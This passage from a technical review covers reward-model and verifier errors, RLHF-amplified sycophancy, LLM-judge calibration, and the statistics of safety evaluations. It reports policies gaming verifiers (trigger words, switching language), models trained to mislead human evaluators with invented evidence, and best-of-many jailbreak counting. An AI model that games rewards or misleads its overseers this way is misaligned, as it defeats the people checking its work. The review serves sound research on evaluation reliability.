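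In the opposite case, the researchers had the verifier reject every answer written in English. At the start, it rejected nearly all correct answers, and J was close to 0. Qwen3 got around this by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 by inserting repeated English words that caused the language detector to make errors. Accuracy then improved, but later than usual.

Using J assumes that the error rates stay constant, which they do under random flips but not when the policy can change how often an error occurs. Training then tends to make false negatives rarer, because they reduce the policy's reward, and false positives more common, because they increase it.

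A verifier that makes strictly fewer errors can still lead to worse outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss checker to accept wrong results on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong results it accepted. Outcomes were worse than with the symmetric range, especially for OLMo3, probably because the reward now pushed the policy towards overestimating or underestimating every sum.

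The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger OLMo3 model with 32 billion parameters. They did not fully hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the trigger did no harm, but near-miss errors that had only caused a plateau in the other models made its accuracy collapse at most settings. The damage an error does therefore depends on the model being trained as well as the verifier.

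When a perfect checker was used for one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. Some collapses may be easier to prevent, since Rentschler and Roberts's evaluator needed the correct answer in only 1% of its prompts.

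### Errors in real verifiers

An arithmetic checker that accepts the word "python" is artificial. The review of 58 studies is the best evidence on whether ordinary verifiers behave the same way. Gupta and Joshi conclude that ordinary verifiers largely do, and that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often it occurs.

| Reward and its error | Can the policy trigger it? | Result |
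|---|---|---|
| LLM judge that accepts stock opening phrases | Yes | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| LLM judge giving yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics | Yes, once found | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers |
| Incomplete tests for short programs | No | Training reward rose by 8.4 points, with almost no change in true accuracy |
| Answer key containing the model's own mistakes | No | Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong entries and 9.8 with 100% |
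| Rules that reject correct answers in unusual formats | No reward to gain | 51.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% after repair |

The third and fourth rows show that a systematic error is not always exploitable. An incomplete test accepts certain wrong programs for one problem, and probably no single habit would earn the reward on every problem. In that study, undeserved rewards did not become more common over 800 steps. Similarly, a wrong entry in an answer key teaches a wrong answer to one question. Such errors do harm roughly in proportion to their number, much as random errors do.

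Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Switching from rules to a language model can thus replace errors that slow learning with errors the policy may exploit. But one reward model accepted only 2% of bad answers and rejected 39% of good ones, and rules that check a proxy for the real goal can also be exploited.

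An exploitable error does harm only after the policy finds it. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge that scored answers against a rubric, the policy began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. A short test run could therefore miss an error that ruins a longer one. More capable policies may also find errors that weaker ones miss, although most of the evidence comes from small models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

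Corrections designed for random errors do not reliably work on systematic ones. They rescale the learning signal using known error rates, as the label-flip correction does for preference data. They worked when errors depended only on whether an answer was correct, but one failed on answer keys containing the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. No study in the review tested them against an error the model could exploit.

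Retraining the judge on known triggers works better. In one study it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But when the researchers searched again, they found new triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

### How training amplifies agreement with false claims

With human feedback, the errors in the reward come from people, and the best-studied example is a bias toward agreeing with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace this bias from preference labels to the trained model. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

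Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can teach a reward model to favour one group over the other. For each such mixed pair, take the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average over all mixed pairs:

mixed-pair bias = average of log(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

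A positive value does not simply mean that people usually prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine of ten mixed pairs people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and that the tenth contains a correction so clear that they choose it 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but the statistic is

(9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10 = −0.09

and the reward favours correction on average.

As in the theory of ensembles described earlier, suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when

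average of e^(r/λ) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/λ) over correcting answers

For weak optimization, this reduces to comparing average rewards, so a positive mixed-pair bias is enough. For strong optimization, the highest rewards dominate both averages, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if the average reward favours correction.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 30% of the time, and labellers choose the agreeing answer in 60% of every kind of mixed pair. The reward gap is 0.41, as with the earlier 60–40 split. Training with λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.25 and raises the rate to 49%. With λ = 0.2, the rate rises to 76%. The labellers' leaning is the same in both cases, but the lower λ means stronger optimization, which amplifies it more. If the model had never agreed with the claim, the rate would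 have stayed at zero, because training multiplies the existing odds.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then took K answers from another model and selected the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-K. Increasing K led to more agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less on the others.

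This confirms the link between reward and behaviour, but the link from labels to reward remains theoretical. The experiments measured reward models, not the labellers behind them, and other evidence on whether people prefer agreeable answers is mixed. Since the reward favoured correction on most prompts, the overall effect of training also depends on how large the gaps in reward are. In the one pair of models compared, the version trained with a reward model agreed with false claims more often than the earlier version.

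Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would prevent an increase in sycophancy, which is a penalty on answers that agree with a false claim. They have not tested this change in training. The penalty requires a detector that recognises such agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### When training makes people's judgements worse

If a policy learns to trigger the errors of a reward model that imitates people, it may also learn to trigger the errors of the people themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by showing people a model's answers from before and after training. The model answered questions about long stories and solved programming problems. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to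 judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted the model's answers to questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task | Reward during training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

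The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Most evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so the result was not due to a few careless people. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their answers about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In a further test, models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

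The experiment became a standard example of a bias that grows during training, but later work has weakened it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models were never given the stories, so they had no basis for checking the policy's answers. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and training could reward only persuasive argument. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

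They then repeated the second experiment in the table with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as it had in the original experiment. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it may not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original. They did not rerun the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault.

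Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies also cut long inputs during training, and that withholding the story imitates real evaluators, who have no time to check a long text. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a model of weak supervision, but it is less convincing as support for the original claim that the effect arises from standard practice, because their paper did not mention either limitation.

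The human results still show that an evaluator's false-positive rate depends partly on how the policy was trained, since the rate rose when the policy trained on a reward that could not check the facts. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown how much the rate would rise, if at all, when both the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

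## Recalibrating LLM judges against human labels

An LLM judge's mistakes can be random on each answer and still bias the share of answers it passes, because a yes-or-no verdict on any given answer can be wrong in only one direction. The judge can only err by passing a bad answer or failing a good one.

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, purely by chance. If a model is right 50% of the time, the judge passes 60% of its answers (45 points from good answers and 15 from bad ones). If another model is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 66%. Both scores are too high, and a 10-point difference between the models looks like 6 points. As with the judge described earlier, the two kinds of mistake cancel at only one accuracy, here 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this judge as its main example.

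### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a remedy in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Write p for the share of good answers, and FP and FN for the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The earlier formula for the expected pass rate then simplifies to

pass rate = FP + J × p

where J = 1 − FP − FN is Youden's index, here 0.6. The judge multiplies every difference between models by J, which is why 10 points became 6. Solving for p gives the correction:

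p = (pass rate − FP) / J

For the first model, this is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50, and for the second it is (0.66 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.60.

The correction removes the bias but increases random error. Dividing by a J of 0.6 makes the random error in the pass rate two-thirds larger, so with 1,000 verdicts the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.6 points. For a judge with a J of 0.2, the correction would multiply the standard error by five.

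These figures assume that the team knows the judge's error rates. In practice it has to estimate them on a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have marked. If r is the pass rate on n test answers, and the calibration set has n₀ bad answers and n₁ good ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × FP(1 − FP)/n₀ + p² × FN(1 − FN)/n₁] / J²

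With 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the example gives

(0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36 = 0.00275

or a standard error of 5.2 points. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would only reduce the standard error to 4.6 points.

Lee and colleagues build a 95% confidence interval from this formula, with small adjustments for small samples. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval calculated without accounting for the judge's mistakes almost never contained it, except at a few accuracy values.

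### How many labels, and of which answers

In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge passes 30% of the answers, which is also its false-positive rate, so the corrected accuracy is 0. This makes the example unusually favourable, because accuracy can't be negative and the lower half of the interval is cut off. For a model that is right half the time, the variance formula implies that the same precision requires about 640 labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

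A team can save some labels by choosing how many good and bad answers to include. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each to get a rough idea of the error rates, and then aim for

bad answers / good answers = (1/pass rate − 1) × √(FP/FN)

If a model is right 95% of the time, the judge in the example passes 87% of its answers and the ratio is 0.26, so about four-fifths of the labels should go to good answers. This reduces the calibration part of the variance by about a third compared with an even split. For a model that is right half the time, the reduction is almost zero. The team also needs a way to find good and bad answers before paying for new labels, such as an older labelled dataset.

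On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias for all six models tested. The intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could not separate models of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly instead of its two error rates. People mark a random sample of the answers, and the judge marks these and many more:

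estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the labelled answers

Suppose people mark 200 answers from the first model and find 100 good and 100 bad. The judge accepts 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, 120 in total. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (100 − 120)/200 = −0.10, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

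Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate:

variance of the judge's marks / number of unlabelled answers + variance of the differences / number of labelled answers

The differences between the judge's labels and the human labels vary little if the judge usually agrees with people. If it often disagrees, PPI can be noisier than the human labels alone. A weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain average of the human labels fixes this, because with the best weight it is never less precise than the human labels alone. In the example with 1,000 unlabelled answers, the best weight for the PPI estimate is 0.52.

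| Method, with 200 human labels | Bias | Standard error, 1,000 judge verdicts | Standard error, unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 10 points | 1.5 points | 0 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | About 0 | 5.2 points | 4.6 points |
| PPI | 0 | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| PPI with the best weight | 0 | 2.9 points | 2.8 points |

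In this example, a team that used the Rogan–Gladen correction would have done better to ignore the judge and average its 200 human labels. The correction uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and makes no use of the share of labelled answers that were good, which was half.

Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the correction does better when the model being evaluated is right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where judging seems to be easier.

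### When the calibration answers differ from the test answers

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the labelled answers are not a random sample of the answers being tested. It assumes only that the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers are the same in both sets. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, and this average depends on the proportion of answers that are good.

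Suppose the model being tested is still right 50% of the time, but the team reuses an old calibration set with a different share of good answers. The judge's error rates are 30% and 10% on both sets.

| Good answers in the calibration set | Rogan–Gladen estimate | PPI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 60% |

In the last row, the judge's mistakes happen to cancel out in the calibration set, so PPI estimates no bias and leaves the incorrect 60% figure unchanged. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations over this range.

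Neither method works if the error rates change. If the judge accepts 20% of bad answers in the calibration set but 30% in the test set, and half the answers in both are good, Rogan–Gladen estimates the share of good answers in the test set at 57% and PPI at 55%. A fresh random sample of the test answers satisfies both assumptions, and PPI is then better because it is more precise. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful for reusing old labels, when there is good reason to think the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as before.

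### How many human labels a judge can save

Even the best correction saves fewer labels than one might hope. Dorner and colleagues show that, however many verdicts the judge gives, the number of human labels is effectively multiplied by at most

1 / (1 − squared correlation between human and judge marks)

In the main example, the squared correlation is 0.375, so the factor is 1.6 and 200 labels are worth at most 320.

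They also prove that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge marks 90 of the answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, the squared correlation is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. A better model fails less often, and a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model cannot reliably identify those failures.

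In 2024 experiments on the knowledge test MMLU and on MT-Bench, the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The theorem does not depend on the generation of models, and it is most restrictive for new models that may be better than any available judge. It does not apply when the judge grades answers more accurately than the model produces them, which may be possible on tasks where checking is easier than solving.

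### Error rates that differ between systems

If a judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every system, its raw scores still rank the systems correctly as long as J is positive. If the rates differ between systems, the ranking can be wrong, and using one set of error rates to correct every system's score does not fix it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from safety testing. Two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. It nevertheless reports an attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The following error rates produce these results:

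| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies the judge misses | 24% | 10% |
| Safe replies the judge flags as harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

For system A, the judge's missed harmful replies outnumber the safe replies it wrongly flags, so the measured rate is too low. The reverse is true for system B, so its measured rate is too high. If a team estimated the error rates on system B and used them for both systems, it would get the correct 50% for B but (0.46 − 0.30)/0.6 = 27% for A. The false gap between the systems would grow from 14 to 23 points. Correcting each system with its own error rates gives 50% for both.

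The example is invented, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular style of safe response as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Another judge flagged replies that contained only a special token. The type of attack can also matter. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may lead the model to produce confused replies that judges wrongly count as harmful.

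Dorner and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the judge ranks the better model below the worse one. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and marks a model's answer correct if it matches its own. Two models get the same 80 questions right, and then a few more:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 85 | 95 |
| Matches where the judge is right | 80 | 80 |
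| Matches where the judge is wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 95 | 85 |

The better model loses points because it disagrees with the judge on the questions the judge gets wrong. On MMLU, which has four options per question, Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate and ranked ten leading models badly out of order.

A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 85% of answers, its score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, such a judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points or less, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

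The same problem affects tests of a new version against an old one. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, so J is 0.85. If these rates hold for both versions, a true gain of 2 points looks like 1.7 points. But suppose the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and 65% of the new version's answers are good. The measured change is then

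0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points

and a real improvement looks like a slight decline.

### Labels from every system, or limits on the error rates

The most dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers from every system and correct each system's score with its own labels. Dorner and colleagues show that, given enough data, the ranking will be right if the remaining bias in every score is less than half the smallest gap between any two systems. They recommend prediction-powered inference (PPI) because it is unbiased. Labels for one system can't be used to correct another, so 200 labels for each of ten systems means 2,000 in total.

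Measuring small differences takes far more labels. In Schultzberg's example, measuring the 3-point drop in the judge's acceptance rate with a standard error of 1 point would take labels for about 2,000 good answers from each version. A smaller sample can still put an upper bound on the bias, which may be enough to show that a large measured gain is real.

A team without human labels for every system can report a range for each system's true attack success rate. Suppose earlier tests suggest that, for any system, the judge misses 10 to 24% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 to 30% of safe ones. A measured rate of 46% for one system is then compatible with true rates from 27% to 50%, and a measured rate of 60% for another with true rates from 50% to 73%. The ranges meet at 50%, so the measurements do not show that the two systems differ. The judge's error rates on a new system might also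 fall outside the assumed limits, which would make the reported range unreliable.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use limits on the error rates to get a more precise estimate from few labels. Their method has three steps:

1. People label a small sample of the system's answers, and the judge marks the same sample and a much larger one.
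2. The labelled sample gives a plausible range for each error rate. If the judge catches 8 of 10 failures, for example, a 75% interval for the share it catches runs from about 60% to 88%.
3. An algorithm finds the failure rate and error rates that make all the marks most probable, while keeping the error rates within those ranges.

On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of possibly unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best alternatives, including PPI with tuned weights. That is roughly the improvement 10% more labels would give. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, increased the advantage to as much as 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

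If the limits are wrong, the bias they cause does not shrink as the data grow. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the most important rate to get right is how often the judge flags answers that are fine. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers, for a total of 11.6% flagged. If the team assumes that the judge wrongly flags 9% instead, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

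(0.116 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.09) = 3.2%

which is more than half as high again as the true rate. Underestimating the share of failures caught by one point would leave the estimate at 2.0%. For a safe system, it is therefore more useful to check a large number of harmless replies than to look for a few more failures.

### Making judges ignore length and style

The corrections so far fix the average score but do not change individual verdicts. Developers who use a judge to choose between answers need better verdicts. One approach is to estimate how much the judge favours a feature, such as length, and subtract that amount from each score. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach depends on an assumption that developers cannot test using the judge's comparisons.

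One experiment used sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements, with authoritative but empty phrases added to some answers regardless of quality. Judges had to find the five best answers in each set. For five cheap judges that favored these phrases, the adjustment raised the share of the best five they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. The share for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50% to 82%. Leading models did not have this bias, so the adjustment made no difference to their results.

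The adjustment worked because the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality. If better answers also tend to be more elaborate, the adjustment subtracts real quality along with the bias. In their simulations, it stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature being adjusted for reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. Comparisons alone cannot reveal this correlation, for the same reason that judges' scores cannot reveal an error the judges share.

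Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. One is to apply the adjustment only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With ten or more labels, no harmful adjustment passed this check in 6,000 trials, although the sample was too limited to rule out a rate of up to 6%. The other is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, as in the rewriting tests described earlier.

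Another approach is to train the judge itself. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write answers that contained errors but had an appealing feature, such as a confident tone, citations or neat formatting. They then trained small judges to prefer a better answer that did not emphasize that feature. To test the judges, they measured how many correct verdicts became wrong after they added one of 12 biasing features, such as extra length for the worse answer or a statement that most people preferred it.

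| Judge | Verdicts spoiled, ordinary training | Verdicts spoiled, bias-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% |

For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2025, scored 10.2% without any special training.

Along with this improvement came a modest loss of accuracy. All three judges lost between 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. On three other benchmarks, the judge with written verdicts lost up to 2.5 points, while the reward models gained slightly. Training the judge with written verdicts on more biased pairs did not help. With equal numbers of biased and ordinary pairs, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.7% to 53.2%, and it was no more resistant to bias than with a quarter as many biased pairs.

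These judges may also have learned the opposite bias. After bias-aware training, the Llama reward model was right on 83.7% of the pairs with an added feature but on only 77.2% of the original pairs. A judge that ignored the feature should do about equally well on both. In training, the appealing feature was always in the worse answer, and the test mostly followed the same pattern for style. The judge could therefore do well by treating confidence or neat formatting as a sign of a bad answer. The rewriting and filtering may also have left pairs that were easier to judge. Adding the feature to the better answer in half of the pairs would help separate the two explanations.

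### When the human labels are wrong too

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so random errors in the labels cause the same problem as a judge's random errors. If people mislabel 5% of both good and bad answers, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 86% of the time, and PPI will estimate the 86%. Taking the majority of three labels per answer would raise this figure to 89.4%, if the labeling errors are independent.

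Adding labellers doesn't help when people and the judge make the same mistakes. Of the 200 labelled answers, 100 are good and 100 are bad. The judge accepts 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Suppose 20 of those 30 bad answers are worded so confidently that people accept them too, much as the crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* missed errors in assertive answers.

| | Measured against the truth | Measured against the human labels |
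|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 100 | 120 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Judge's false-negative rate | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Corrected share of good answers | 50% | 60% |

With the human labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.60 − 0.125)/0.792 = 0.60, the same as the judge's uncorrected pass rate, and PPI also gives 60%. The team would conclude that its judge was accurate and its original score unbiased, although the score is 10 percentage points higher than the share of answers that are right.

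## Safety evaluation scores: error bars, unstable refusals and tests the model recognises

A safety score can mislead even if every answer was graded correctly. The model might have answered differently on another run, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. These errors are random, so sampling more answers and using more questions reduces them. But a model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, which causes a bias that repeating the test does not remove.

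### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, which stand for a larger population that the developer cares about. The two add up:

total variance = variance between questions' expected scores (data) + average variance of the answers to one question (prediction)

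These are the question and answer terms of the *CyclicJudge* formula. Without the terms that involve judges, the average score over n questions with g answers each has a variance of

(data variance + prediction variance / g) / n

Suppose a reply scores 1 if the model complies with a harmful request and 0 if it refuses. Each of the three models below receives 100 requests and complies 10% of the time on average.

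| Model's behaviour | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard error, 1 try each | Standard error, 10 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies with 10% of requests, never with the rest | 0.09 | 0 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Complies 20% of the time with half the requests, never with the rest | 0.01 | 0.08 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Complies 10% of the time with every request | 0 | 0.09 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |

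With one try per request, the standard error is the same for all three models. Extra tries don't reduce it for the first model, because that model's score depends only on which requests are in the test.

Some developers calculate error bars by running the same questions several times and measuring how much the score varies. Wang points out that this leaves out data noise. For the first model in the table, every run would give the same score, so the error bar would have zero width, although the true standard error is 3 points. Such an error bar is right only if the developer cares only about those questions, for example because the test is a complete list of things the model must never do.

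### Comparing two models on the same questions

Many safety claims compare two models, such as a new version and the old one. If models A and B answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive if the models tend to do well on the same questions. A paired comparison takes the difference in scores on each question, so a positive covariance makes its error bar smaller. An unpaired comparison combines the models' separate error bars and leaves out the covariance, as if the models had answered different questions.

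Wang's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For two models that are each right about half the time, the unpaired standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.25/164), or about 5.5 points. A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 11 points here.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
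|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

At 50% accuracy, half the variance is data noise and half is prediction noise, according to the model of question difficulty that Wang fits to the data. Averaging removes the prediction noise, and pairing removes most of the data noise because similar models tend to fail the same questions. Either method alone roughly halves the variance, and both together remove nearly all of it. The differences in the last column are still a little too small to plan a test around, since a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time.

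Averaging can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ in safety tests. Pairing will help less if two models refuse different requests. It also does not correct for a judge whose error rates differ between the models.

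### Refusals that change from one try to the next

Whether a model refuses a given request varies between tries more than many benchmarks allow for. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows how often a request received more than one label.

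| Model | All 20 tries | Five tries at temperature 0 | Five tries at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

One unusual reply in 20 is enough to count a request as unstable, so the flip rate rises with the number of tries. Many flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. The average flip rate across the models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

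The judge, Haiku, caused some of the flips too. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, yet Haiku labelled the identical replies inconsistently for nine of them. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The true number is probably higher, because this check works only when all five replies match exactly.

Instability was greatest where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By this measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

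Larsen also calculated that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a test using one randomly chosen try per request would misclassify about 7.5% of requests, judged against the most common of the 20 labels. Three tries reduced this to 4.9% and ten to 2.2%. Compared with the majority of five tries at the same temperature, a single try was wrong for 1.3% of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. For a model's overall score this seems unlikely. Llama complied in 5.9% of its replies, by the judge that Larsen used for this analysis. With one try for each of 876 requests, the standard error of that rate is about

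√(0.059 × 0.941/876) = 0.008

or 0.8 points, and this includes data noise. Chance compliances on some requests largely make up for chance refusals on others. Single tries are a bigger problem for a developer who needs to know which requests a model will answer. They also say little about what happens when somebody asks many times.

### One try or many

The attack success rate can mean at least two things. One is the share of single tries that succeed. The other is the share of requests for which at least one of many tries succeeds. If each try has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in g tries is

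1 − (1 − p)^g

With p at 1% and 392 tries, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two techniques for getting past a model's refusals, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the technique with the 89% rate, researchers generated 392 replies to each request, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that reply was harmful. For the other technique, they generated only one reply to each request. The two rates measure different quantities, so they do not show which technique works better.

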